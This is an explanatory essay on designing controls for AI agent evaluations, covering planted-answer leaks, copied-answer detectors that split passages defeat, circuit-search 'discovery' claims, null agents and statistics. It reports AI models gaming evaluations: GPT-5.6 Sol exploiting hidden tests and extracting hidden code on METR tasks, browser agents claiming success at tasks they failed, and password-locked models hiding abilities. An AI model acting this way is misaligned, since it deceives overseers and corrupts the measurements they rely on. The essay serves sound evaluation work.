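One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In CLEAN, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered with Resnais's own name and two others. In GOLD, it was given the planted sentence and correctly answered Alain Robbe-Grillet. In SHAM, the planted sentence credited the screenplay to Oldham County, and the model answered "Oldham County".

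The question, model, tools and grading rule stayed the same across conditions. Luo and Peng tested each model on 135 questions with each of four ways of looking things up, such as a search command and a helper agent, for a total of 540 runs per model in each condition. All four methods used the same store of passages, so they are variations on one experiment.

### Why the comparison needs a wrong answer

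A model may score higher in GOLD than in CLEAN because it copied the planted answer, but the extra sentence could also change the score in other ways. It might make the passage a better match for the model's search, so that the model reads something useful it would otherwise have missed, or it might lead the model to stop searching sooner.

A further run with Llama, in which Luo and Peng matched the style of the passages more strictly, shows that such effects occur. In CLEAN, the model answered 55 of the 135 questions correctly and failed the other 80. In SHAM, it answered 11 of those 80 correctly, even though the planted answers were wrong, and failed 14 of the 55. The total number of correct answers fell by only 3, although 25 results changed.

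The three conditions can be written as a small piece of algebra. Let *g* be the effect of having an extra sentence whatever it says, *h* the help from a correct answer, and *d* the damage from a wrong one. If the effects simply add up, then

GOLD − CLEAN = *g* + *h*

SHAM − CLEAN = *g* − *d*

GOLD − SHAM = *h* + *d*

Subtracting SHAM from GOLD removes *g*, so a positive difference shows that success depends on whether the planted answer is correct. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the correct answer helping and how much from the incorrect one hurting.

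| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD − CLEAN | SHAM − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | +18.0 | −8.0 | +25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | +16.9 | −7.0 | +23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | +11.3 | −7.8 | +19.1 |

GOLD beat SHAM by 19.1 to 25.9 points, and all three 95% intervals lie well above zero, so the models were clearly following the planted answers. But 7 or 8 points of each difference come from SHAM's wrong answers lowering the score below CLEAN. GOLD − CLEAN, which is 11.3 to 18.0 points, is the better measure of how much a leak inflates a score.

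Even that figure includes *g*, the unknown effect of adding a sentence regardless of what it says. If *g* is zero, Llama's results imply 18 points of help and 8 of damage. If *g* adds 5 points, they imply 13 of each. A fourth condition, with a sentence in the same place that names no answer, would measure *g* and make it possible to calculate help and damage separately. Luo and Peng acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

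Some of the wrong answers were also implausible. The matching only distinguished numbers, names and other text, so one wrong answer named a county as the writer of a screenplay. A careful agent would reject such an answer, so SHAM probably did less damage than plausible wrong answers would have.

### An answer split between two passages

Luo and Peng also tried to detect copied answers from the record of a run. For each passage the model read, their detector multiplies the share of the question's words that appear in the passage by the share of the words in the model's answer that appear there. The run's score is the highest product. A passage that contains both the question and the answer scores close to 1, so a planted sentence should too.

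The detector had to distinguish cases where the model failed in CLEAN but succeeded in GOLD after seeing the planted sentence from ordinary successes in CLEAN. It did this well, with an AUROC between 0.925 and 0.968 for the three models. In the stricter Llama run, checking only for the answer's text scored 0.509, no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because a model that succeeds without the planted sentence will usually have read the answer somewhere too.

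Then they split the planted information between two passages so that neither was enough alone. For a question about who a film was dedicated to, one passage said the film was dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed" and another said that this key meant Sam Phillips. They ran this version with two models on 36 questions.

| Model | GOLD − CLEAN | SHAM − CLEAN | GOLD − SHAM | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
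| Llama-3.1-8B | +13.9 | +2.1 | +11.8 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +4.2 | −10.4 | +14.6 | 0.142 |

The models still followed the planted answers, but the detector now usually scored runs with a copied answer lower than honest ones (AUROC 0.142). A tester who treated high scores as suspicious would have flagged mostly honest runs. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.858 here, but it would fail badly on the single planted sentences, where the same model's AUROC was 0.968 without the reversal.

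Luo and Peng built the split passages to have this effect by keeping only those in which no single passage scored above 0.25. The result shows that a detector that examines one passage at a time can miss answers copied from split passages. A detector that looked at combinations of passages might do better. The figures are also uncertain because there were only 25 copied answers to detect for Llama and 12 for Qwen.

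The GOLD − SHAM differences for Llama and Qwen are similar but have different causes. Llama gained a lot from correct answers and lost nothing from wrong ones. Most of Qwen's difference came from wrong answers lowering its score, and the 95% interval for its gain from correct answers runs from −4.9 to 13.2 points. The split leak may therefore not have inflated Qwen's score at all.

A difference of zero can also mislead. In another version, Luo and Peng planted the answer in a shortened form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", while the grader still expected the full form. A model that copied the short form would match only one of the two expected words, too few to pass. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell from 73.0% in CLEAN to 62.5% in GOLD, and GOLD − SHAM was −2.0 points. The model may have copied the planted answers and been marked wrong, so this result doesn't show that it ignored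 them. An experimenter can check for this problem before running the models by submitting the planted answers to the grader.

### How a leak can hide a difference between models

Leaks can distort comparisons between models because they don't help every model equally. In CLEAN, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B (95% interval 0.2 to 10.2). In GOLD, it scored 0.6 points lower (95% interval −5.2 to 4.1). The leak removed the evidence that the larger model was better, though it didn't show that the smaller one was. One reason is that the smaller model had more wrong answers for the leak to correct, 178 compared with 151.

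These results come from one question set and three small models, which were about two years old when Luo and Peng released their preprint in July 2026. Newer models might be better at rejecting an absurd answer, or better at assembling a leak from several pieces. The question set included only questions whose answers fit neatly into one planted sentence, so the accepted answers averaged 2.5 words and the rejected ones 8.2. Because the leaks were artificial, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents encounter real ones. The finding that these models follow planted answers seems secure, but the effects could be much larger or smaller in agents now in use.

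### Searching for a circuit with less and less information

*Discovery or Recall?* concerns a different kind of success, in which a language model appears to discover the structure of a problem. The researchers ran the experiments on a computing cluster at Yale University. The work is presented on an unreviewed web page with no named author or date, and apparently no accompanying paper, so its results deserve more caution than those of a published study. However, the page gives the counts behind its claims, so readers can check much of the reasoning.

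The models designed quantum circuits, which are programs for quantum computers. A circuit applies operations called gates to qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and training adjusts the settings of some gates. The researchers used the search system introduced in *ShinkaEvolve*. In each generation, a language model edits a circuit, and a fixed routine trains the new version and scores it. Circuits with high scores are more likely to be edited again.

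In the first task, the circuit reads a tic-tac-toe position and reports whether crosses have won, circles have won, or neither. Each of the nine cells has its own qubit. A gate can link any three qubits, so there are 84 possible placements, 8 of which are winning lines. *Symmetry Alone Is Not an Ansatz* (Baumann, Linnhoff-Popien and Stein, 2026) found that adding gates on the winning lines to a circuit for this task raised its test accuracy from about 68% to 76%. A search that puts its gates on those lines therefore seems to have found which connections matter for the task.

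*Discovery or Recall?* compares three conditions. In the first, a starter file that the model saw in every generation listed the winning lines. In the second, the researchers removed the list and every mention of the game, and renumbered the qubits in a secret order. In the third, they told the models almost nothing except the number of qubits, which gates were legal, and the score of each attempt.

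| Information supplied | Model | Three-qubit gates on winning lines |
|---|---|---|
| Winning lines listed | Three models combined | 916 of 916 |
| Game hidden, qubits renumbered | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 of 89 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 46 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 95 |
| Almost nothing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 180 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 52 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 18 |

The first two conditions differ in their mix of models and number of generations (100 in the first, 30 in the second), as well as in the information. But the first condition had used all eight lines by generation 5, and Haiku took part in both, so the list is still the most likely reason for the perfect score.

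The renumbering matters because removing the game's name doesn't remove a model's knowledge of the game. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the game from the nine inputs and three classes, and proposed a circuit "aligned to the eight winning lines of a 3x3 board". Over five generations it placed eight gates on lines of an ordinary board, but only one of them was on a true line under the new numbering. These circuits scored worse than its earlier ones, and it gave up the idea. The renumbering made this recall recognisable as an error, much as Pfungst's secret choice of a stopping point did with Clever Hans.

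Some of the counts in the second condition are doubtful. GPT-5.6 Sol has 7 gates on winning lines, but another row of results lists it as finding none of the eight lines, and both can't be true in the ordinary sense. Haiku's 35 gates lie on only three different lines, and the next case shows why that matters.

### Working through 12 of 18

In the third condition, GPT-5.6 Sol put 12 of its 18 three-qubit gates on winning lines, or 67%. It had almost no information about the task, so this looks like a real discovery. To see how surprising it is, we need the probability of getting at least 12 hits in 18 gates by chance. If each gate independently hits a line with probability *p*, this is

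P = Σ C(18, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(18 − *k*), summed over *k* from 12 to 18

For gates placed at random, *p* is 8/84, or 9.5%. The first term is 18,564 × 0.0952¹² × 0.9048⁶, or about 5.7 × 10⁻⁹, and the remaining terms bring the total to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Random placement would produce such a result about once in 170 million runs.

That floor is too low because models don't choose qubits at random. The rules allowed two-qubit gates only between qubits in neighbouring cells of the board, which gives 12 pairs. A model that favours well-connected qubits will tend to choose triples that contain two of these pairs. Of the 22 such triples, 6 are winning lines (the three rows and three columns). Such a model would therefore hit a winning line 6/22, or 27.3%, of the time, without any knowledge of the game or help from the score. With this value of *p*, the probability rises to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

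The formula also assumes that the 18 gates were separate decisions. In this kind of search, a new circuit inherits its parent's gates, so a gate that a model chose once can appear in many later circuits. The 12 hits were copies of three choices. One triple appeared seven times, another three times and the third twice. Counting each triple once gives 3 hits out of 7.

| Unit counted | Chance rate 9.5% | Chance rate 27.3% |
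|---|---|---|
| Every gate, 12 of 18 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Distinct triples, 3 of 7 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

Either correction alone leaves a result below the usual 5% threshold, but together they give a probability of 0.29, which is no evidence of discovery. (The formula lets the same triple come up twice, which can't happen when each counts once. An exact calculation gives 0.27.)

The triple that appeared seven times is the only winning line that is also a line on an ordinary board, so a model could have chosen it from memory of the game. Haiku put 56 of its 180 gates on the ordinary board's other diagonal, which was no longer a winning line after the renumbering. Without the shared triple, GPT-5.6 Sol has 2 hits out of 6, which chance would match about half the time.

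The 27.3% floor is based on the assumption that the model always chose well-connected triples and chose among them evenly. If it did so only some of the time, the true floor is lower. The 3 of 7 would be significant at the 5% level if the floor were below about 13%. The researchers could measure the floor by running the same search with the scores shuffled between circuits, so that the scores contained no information about the lines. This would be equivalent to the coin-toss rewards in mathematics training.

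Another problem with the percentages is that their denominator depends on how often the model uses three-qubit gates. GPT-5.6 Sol used them in 14 of 73 circuits and Haiku in 56 of 59. A model that placed one such gate and happened to hit a line would score 100%.

### Whether the score rewarded the winning lines

The strictest test in *Discovery or Recall?* is whether a search finds the two diagonals of the renumbered board. Neither contains a permitted pair, and neither is a line on an ordinary board, so a model could reach them only by following the score or by luck. Only the search that had the list found either one. The researchers conclude that the winning lines were never discovered.

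The counts support that conclusion, but they don't show that the models were incapable of discovering the winning lines. In the second condition, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a test accuracy of 77.8% with very few gates on winning lines, compared with 78.2% for the search that had the list. If a circuit can do almost as well without the lines, finding them would barely raise a search's score. Baumann and colleagues' result doesn't settle this, because they haven't yet compared gates on winning lines with the same number of gates on other triples. Some of their eight-point gain may come from adding three-qubit gates anywhere.

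As a positive control, the researchers could start a search from a circuit that already has gates on the renumbered lines, without saying what the gates are, and see whether the score leads the model to keep them. If it doesn't, they shouldn't expect any search that relies on the score to find those gates.

The third task failed for a simpler reason. The circuit had to classify the states of a ring of eight quantum particles, but the fixed parts of the program already did this, so a circuit with no gates had a test accuracy of 100%. When the researchers changed the scoring to favour small circuits, 49 of Sonnet's 70 proposals were empty circuits. An empty circuit is the null agent for this task, and running it first would have shown that the task couldn't measure discovery.

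### The deleted sentence

The second task gives the strongest case for withholding information. Each record describes a network of eight nodes, with 28 yes-or-no features showing which pairs are linked. The circuit must determine whether the network is connected. Renaming the nodes doesn't change the answer, so a good circuit can share settings across all eight qubits.

In one version, the instructions said that each feature corresponded to a fixed pair of qubits but didn't mention networks or symmetry. In generation 33, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the 28 features "correspond exactly to all unordered pairs of eight qubits", inferred that the data were probably networks, and designed a circuit that treated every qubit alike. Its score rose from 0.869 to 0.937 in that generation. Its best circuit reached 96.0% test accuracy with 26 adjustable settings, while the starting circuit had an accuracy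 of 86.7% with 146 settings.

The researchers first wrote this up as a discovery. Then they removed the information about pairs, and none of the three models produced such a circuit in 80 generations. GPT-5.6 Sol's test accuracy was 90.0%. The models still tried sharing settings between some qubits, such as alternate ones, but never between all eight.

The researchers overstate what they tested when they attribute the whole result to one sentence, because the instructions they print for the two versions differ in several ways. The second version also leaves out the number of features, how the circuit encodes them and how it produces its answer, and it moves the code for all this out of sight. Haiku and Sonnet did not find the symmetric circuit in either version, yet they also lost about three points of accuracy in the second. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's six-point loss may therefore come from the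 other omissions.

Each model also had only one run in each version. One of the three runs with the sentence found the symmetry, and none of the three without it did. If the sentence made no difference, the successful run would still have had a 50% chance of being one of those with the sentence. GPT-5.6 Sol produced five fully symmetric circuits, but they may all descend from the one in generation 33, in which case they count as one success.

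The model's written explanation is better evidence than these counts. It begins with the number 28 and the pairs of qubits, and a model that had neither fact couldn't have reasoned this way. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore probably drew a correct conclusion from something it had been told. That is a useful ability, but a smaller one than finding the symmetry from the scores alone.

### What each method can establish

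Adding an answer shows whether an agent will use it, and withholding information shows whether the agent can succeed without it. In the file task, for example, suppose some agents trust any note they find on the computer, others ignore notes, and agents that read the logs succeed 60% of the time, as before.

| Agent | No note | Note with the right folder | Note with a wrong folder | No note, trail deleted |
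|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the logs, ignores notes | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Reads the logs, but trusts a note | 60% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Guesses, but trusts a note | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |

The second and third agents respond identically to the notes, so comparing their scores with right and wrong notes can't show which of them is capable. It shows only that their scores can't be trusted where notes may be present. Removing the notes distinguishes the two agents, and deleting the logs confirms that the second agent's 60% came from them.

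AcquaBench's models resemble a mixture of these agents. Qwen2.5-32B could answer most of the questions without a leak, scoring 72% in CLEAN, but it followed enough wrong answers in SHAM to lose almost eight points. A large GOLD − SHAM difference is a reason to check the test for leaks, but it doesn't prove that the model's earlier successes came from one.

Withholding the answer gives the clearest result when the agent still succeeds. Anthropic's agents solved 8 of the 11 problems again without the leaked pages, so they didn't need the leak for those 8, though they may have used it the first time. If the agent fails, the cause is harder to identify, because the deletion may have removed something else it needed or the second attempt may have been unlucky. Withholding also can't remove what a model remembers, which is why the tic-tac-toe search needed renumbered qubits as well as a shorter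 file.

A sham control would also strengthen this method. For the network task, the researchers could make two versions of the task, one missing only the sentence about pairs and the other missing only an equally long sentence irrelevant to the symmetry, and run each perhaps twenty times. They should count each run once, however many symmetric circuits it contains.

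## How to choose a discriminator and check that it works

In most of the cases so far, a control that looked reasonable was flawed and misled people until someone tried a different kind of run or analysis.

| Case | Observable | Control | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans | Correct number of taps | Questioners other than the owner | They knew the answers too | Questions that nobody present could answer |
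| Trap tube | Avoiding the hole | A trap turned upside down | People avoid a harmless hole as well | Trying the control on students |
| Poker | Win rate corrected for luck | Estimates of each card's value | Estimates tuned to the same hands can give any result | All 14 players appeared to win |
| Airline customer service | Correct final database | None | An empty reply passed 38% of tasks | An agent that does nothing |
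| Bug fixing | Patch passes the tests | Tests written for the original fix | Wrong patches passed and right ones failed | Stronger tests and human review |
| GPU kernels | Output matches the reference | A reference run | It left its answer in memory | Running the kernel first |
| Mathematics training | Gain in test score | The score before training | Scores rose without correct rewards | Rewards decided by coin toss |
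| Circuit search | Gates on winning lines | Random placement | The models didn't choose at random, and copied gates counted as new choices | Counting each choice once against a realistic floor |

(The poker fault was a deliberate demonstration, not a mistake in a published result.)

### Four kinds of control failure

*Leftover state* is anything that passes from one run to another. If it helps the tested agent, the agent appears to have a capability it lacks, as when a GPU kernel that did nothing got credit for the answer left by the reference. Leftover state that helps only the null agent raises the measured floor and hides a real capability.

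A *shared advantage* helps the agent as much in the control as in the treatment. The strangers who questioned Clever Hans knew the answers, just as his owner did, so he seemed to have a capability he lacked. A shared advantage can also hide a real capability when the tester compares two scores, because helping both sides can erase the difference between them. In AcquaBench, a planted answer erased the larger Qwen model's lead over the smaller one.

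*A control that competent agents would also fail* hides a real capability. The inverted trap is the clearest example. Another is a coding test that requires a particular function name, and so fails an agent that fixed the bug but used a different name.

*A wrong chance baseline* can make luck look like skill if it is too low, as in the circuit search, or skill look like luck if it is too high. It was too high in the foraging experiment, where random key presses happened to suit the task, so a model that scored below them could still have had some skill at foraging.

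Which error is worse depends on the purpose of the test. Someone announcing a discovery should worry most about reporting a capability the model doesn't have, while someone checking that a model can't do something dangerous should worry most about missing a capability it does have.

### The procedure

1. Name the rival explanations. List the ways an agent could succeed without the capability, and the ways a capable agent could fail.
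2. Choose an observable on which they disagree, and write down what each explanation predicts.
3. Fix the scoring before the first run. Decide how to count crashed runs and wins that break the rules.
4. Run null agents, positive controls and sham controls.
5. Swap the order of the runs, and reset everything between them.
6. Compare two identical arms (an arm is a set of runs under one condition). If they differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the set-up.
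7. Only then read the tested agent's result.

The last step is hard to follow because all the results usually arrive together. The US FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline on drug trials, warns that people who know which treatment a patient received may let it affect which statistics they choose or whether they include the patient. Agent testers face the same temptation when a run looks odd. A colleague can hide the arms' labels until the checks are finished.

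### An observable on which the explanations disagree

The agent's own report is the easiest observable to collect, but it can be worthless. An independent researcher had two language models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, operate a web browser on four small tasks, such as logging in to a site. Each model tried each task 20 times, making 160 runs in all. After each run, a program checked whether the page met a success condition that the researcher had fixed in advance and hidden from the agent.

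No agent reported a failure in any of the 160 runs. In 91 of them, the agent claimed success at a task it hadn't completed. Claims of success were about as common after failures as after successes, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. Both models always completed the login task, so checking their reports on that task alone would have made them look perfectly accurate.

In another condition, the researcher broke the session halfway through by deleting the site's cookies and reloading the page. Mistral reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. This is an unusually easy positive control for the agent's report, because the login page was visible again. A tester who ran only this control would have concluded that Mistral reports its failures. One person wrote, ran and checked all of this on very few tasks, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but the case for checking the page instead of asking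 the agent doesn't depend on those rates.

The list made in the first step of the procedure will omit any explanation that nobody has thought of. Epidemiologists partly remedy this with a *negative-control outcome*, which the treatment can't affect but the suspected bias can. Marc Lipsitch and his co-authors set out the method in 2010. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccine in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season, but the difference was virtually the same before the season began, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent. Healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated.

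In the file task, the experimenter could ask for two files in every run and let the agent open one folder for each. The set-up script hides both files in the same way but leaves a trail to only one. The agent can't locate the other file by reading the logs, so if it finds that file in much more than 5% of runs, something else is leaking the location. The experimenter can detect this leak without knowing that it comes from the folder dates.

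This works only if the leak affects both files. A note that names the first file's folder would help with that file but not change the results for the second. *Negative controls* warns more generally that the method may lack sensitivity, because two biases can cancel, and specificity, because a bias can affect the negative control alone. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state the source and expected direction of the bias beforehand, which also makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

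### Scoring a win that breaks the rules

In June, METR (2026) published three very different measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

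| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes about those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have succeeded honestly |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done about as well as on comparable tasks |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | It could have succeeded honestly |

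The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The model's rank also depends on how cheating is scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and behind Claude Mythos, when cheating counts as failure.

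METR already had a standard rule, so it couldn't be accused of choosing the number it preferred. The rule's assumption could still be false, so METR was right to publish all three results. In a safety test, counting cheating runs as failures could hide a real capability, since capable agents take shortcuts too. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

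Closing the exploits and running those tasks again would be more informative. Anthropic did this when its agents found leaked answers to BrowseComp. The testers should change as little else as possible, because METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### What three successes in ten are worth

A null agent that never succeeds doesn't prove that the floor is zero. If the true floor is *f*, the probability of no firings in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

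*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

No firings in 10 runs is therefore still consistent with a floor as high as 26%. The bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs without a firing, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. If the floor, the success rate of an agent without the skill, is 38%, as on τ-bench's airline tasks, an unskilled agent would average 3.8 successes in ten runs and would get at least three 80% of the time. If the floor is 0.1%, an unskilled agent would get at least three about once in 8 million sets of ten runs.

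The philosopher Deborah Mayo describes the difference in terms of *severity*. A claim passes a severe test only if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. At the higher floor, an unskilled agent would have scored below three only 20% of the time, so the claim that the agent is skilled has passed a very weak test. At the lower floor, the same three successes mean that the claim has passed a severe test. A check on the discriminator must also be severe. The browser researcher's first script for confirming a pattern in the failures could only print 100%, because it never examined the successful runs.

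*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a real result with these numbers. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

An agent is very unlikely to complete a long chain of steps by luck. If it had an 80% chance at each of 32 steps and only one try, it would finish 0.8³² of the time, or 0.08%. This is only an illustration, because real agents can retry and the steps aren't independent, but it suggests that no agent completes the range by guessing.

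The published runs alone can't establish such a low floor. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished in 10 runs with the full budget of 100 million tokens, which allows a true completion rate of up to 26%. At that rate, it would complete three or more of its next ten attempts half the time, so Mythos Preview's completions alone are weak evidence that it was better than Opus 4.6. Six earlier models together had 40 full-budget runs without a completion. If they all had the same chance of finishing, it was probably below about 7%. At 7%, three or more completions in ten would occur only 3% of the time. These models have many of the necessary skills, so the floor for a null agent, which is unskilled, should be lower still.

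A low guessing rate doesn't rule out a shortcut that skips most of the chain, so the record of steps is a more useful check. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If the three complete runs had all 32 steps, the other seven averaged only about 18, and most of Mythos Preview's lead came from those three. Someone would have to read the logs to tell whether it solved a hard step that usually stops other models or found a way round it.

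Later tests make a fluke much less likely. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The rise from the earlier Mythos Preview's 3 to the newer version's 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there, but AISI had warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office network before reaching them.

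The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

### Forty runs per arm

The comparison needs more than a floor. Suppose the experimenter runs the file task 40 times with each of three agents: the script that opens a folder at random, the system administrator and the agent under test.

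| Agent | Successes in 40 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 2 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| Positive control | 34 | 85% | 70% to 94% |
| Tested agent | 22 | 55% | 38% to 71% |

The tested agent leads the null agent by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 33 to 67. Some of its successes may still be guesses. If it follows the trail in a share *s* of runs and guesses in the rest, its success rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, where *f* is the floor. This gives

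*s* = (success rate − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

With a floor of 5%, *s* is 53% for the tested agent and 84% for the administrator. The formula counts every success above the floor as skill, so the date-sorter would also get a high *s*.

### Whether the test can detect the ability

The administrator's 34 successes matter most when the tested agent does badly. If the agent had succeeded only 3 times, his score would show that it had failed at something others could do. If he had also succeeded only 3 times, we could learn almost nothing about the agent's capability from its failure.

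Drug trialists call this property *assay sensitivity*, which the FDA guideline defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either it doesn't work or the trial couldn't have shown that it does. In conditions such as depression and anxiety, drugs that are known to work often fail to beat the placebo, even in well-run trials. The guideline recommends a three-arm trial that compares the new drug with both a placebo and a drug known to work. If the drug known to work beats the placebo, the trial was sensitive enough to detect an effect of that size.

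The same problem affects claims that two agents are equally good. Two agents will look alike if a broken task stops both, just as two drugs will look alike if neither works in the trial. According to the guideline, people running a trial also have less reason to be careful when they hope to find no difference, since many kinds of sloppiness make differences smaller. A developer that hopes to show its model lacks a dangerous ability is in a similar position.

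METR's 2024 guidelines for such tests therefore require evaluators to try to get the best out of the model. Evaluators should fix failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, and then explain every remaining failure. They should also try the whole procedure on a reference model whose approximate score they know. Another suggested check uses a "password-locked" model, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure doesn't uncover the hidden ability, a low score from another model isn't reassuring.

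METR also warns that a lucky guess may be able to score well if an agent occasionally succeeds on tasks that should be far too hard for it, or if its scores on one task vary wildly, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses, which it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

Laboratories that screen thousands of chemicals for possible drugs summarise the separation between their controls in one number, the *Z′ factor*, which Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg introduced in 1999:

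Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn)/|μp − μn|

Here μp and σp are the mean and standard deviation of the positive control, and μn and σn are those of the negative control. A perfect test scores 1. At 0, the bands extending three standard deviations either side of each mean just touch, and below 0 they overlap.

A single pass or fail in the file task has a Z′ of about −1.2, so one run can't reliably separate the administrator from the null agent. Averages over more runs vary less, and Z′ rises to 0.66 for averages over 40 runs. It would take 19 runs per arm to reach 0.5, the absolute minimum for a large screen according to Harvard's ICCB-Longwood Screening Facility.

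Bar and Zweifach (2020) argue that the Z′ cutoff of 0.5 has little justification and keeps researchers from running useful tests. They simulated a screen of 40,000 compounds, about 100 of which strongly inhibited their target. When they set the threshold so that four-fifths of the flagged compounds were truly strong inhibitors, a test with a Z′ of 0.5 found 84% of the strong inhibitors, and a test with a Z′ of 0.1 still found 58%. Tests with a low Z′ did considerably worse when the noise varied with the strength of the signal. The noise in agent scores often varies this way, since pass rates near 50% vary more than rates near 0% or 100%.

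The cutoff also encourages researchers to use unrealistically strong positive controls. An administrator who does this every day will give a better Z′ than a novice who can follow a log slowly, but the novice may be more like the agents researchers want to detect. Mistral's broken browser session was a control of this kind. Z′ also measures only how well the two chosen controls separate. It would stay at 0.66 even if the folder dates revealed the answer, because neither the null agent nor the administrator uses them.

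### A reset that fails

Now suppose the clean-up script, which deletes the hidden file after each run, stops working partway through. Old copies pile up in other folders, and the grader accepts any of them. The null agent now succeeds in 15 of 40 runs, while the other two scores stay at 34 and 22.

| Quantity | Null agent succeeds 2 times | Null agent succeeds 15 times |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one success | 17 | 2.3 |
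| Tested agent's lead over the null agent | 50 points (33 to 67) | 17.5 points (−4 to 39) |
| Estimated share of runs in which it followed the trail | 53% | 28% |
| Administrator's lead over the null agent | 80 points (67 to 93) | 47.5 points (29 to 66) |
| Z′ for averages over 40 runs | 0.66 | 0.16 |

The administrator's lead still holds, so the test can still detect a strong ability, but the interval for the tested agent's lead now includes zero. If one agent in five can follow the trail, a single success with the working script would have raised the probability that this agent can follow it from 20% to 81%. With the broken script, a success raises it to only 36%.

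The 37.5% floor is an estimate from a sample with 15 successes, and a comparison that allows for chance in both arms gives a *p*-value of about 0.12. If the experimenter instead treats the floor as exact, she will calculate about a 2% chance of 22 or more successes and call the result significant.

Her conclusion should depend on which arms had the fault. If only the null agent's machine had it, the high floor is an error and the tested agent's 22 successes may all be sound. The fault would then be hiding a real capability. If every machine had it, some of the 22 successes were probably leftover copies, and the original 50-point lead would have been false. The totals fit both possibilities. Counting the copies left on each machine might show which is true, but it is safer to repair the script and repeat every arm it may have affected.

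Comparing identical arms would have caught the fault even if she hadn't suspected the script. Suppose the null agent succeeded in 3 of its first 20 runs and 12 of its last 20. The agent and the task hadn't changed, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The two arms should run one after the other for this check, but she should alternate them when comparing different agents, so that any drift affects both equally.

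Identical arms can also prevent a false alarm. The browser researcher repeated the login task in eight sessions with another model, Llama-3.3-70B. In 34 of 89 runs, the model logged in and then clicked "Logout" before declaring success. The rate in a session ranged from 10% to 60%. This spread is consistent with chance, so it doesn't establish the researcher's conclusion that the underlying rate varies. Most of the sessions had only ten runs, and a chi-squared test shows that a constant rate of 38% would produce at least this much spread more than a third of the time.

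The experimenter should also confirm that each change to the set-up reached the agent. Two of the browser researcher's three disruptions altered nothing the agent could see. In one round, a bug warned the agent by adding a description of the disruption to its prompt, and all three disruptions appeared to prevent the failure. A change can also fail to reach the agent when a script removes a sentence from a prompt by searching for its exact wording. If a single character differs, the script removes nothing, and the experiment will find no effect because the treatment is identical to the control.

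### What finite tests can't certify

Even with sound controls, inferring an agent's general ability from its runs requires assumptions. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove some of the limits on such inferences in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. If tasks are drawn at random from a known distribution, a tester can estimate the agent's average success on that distribution without knowing anything about how the agent works. The number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error.

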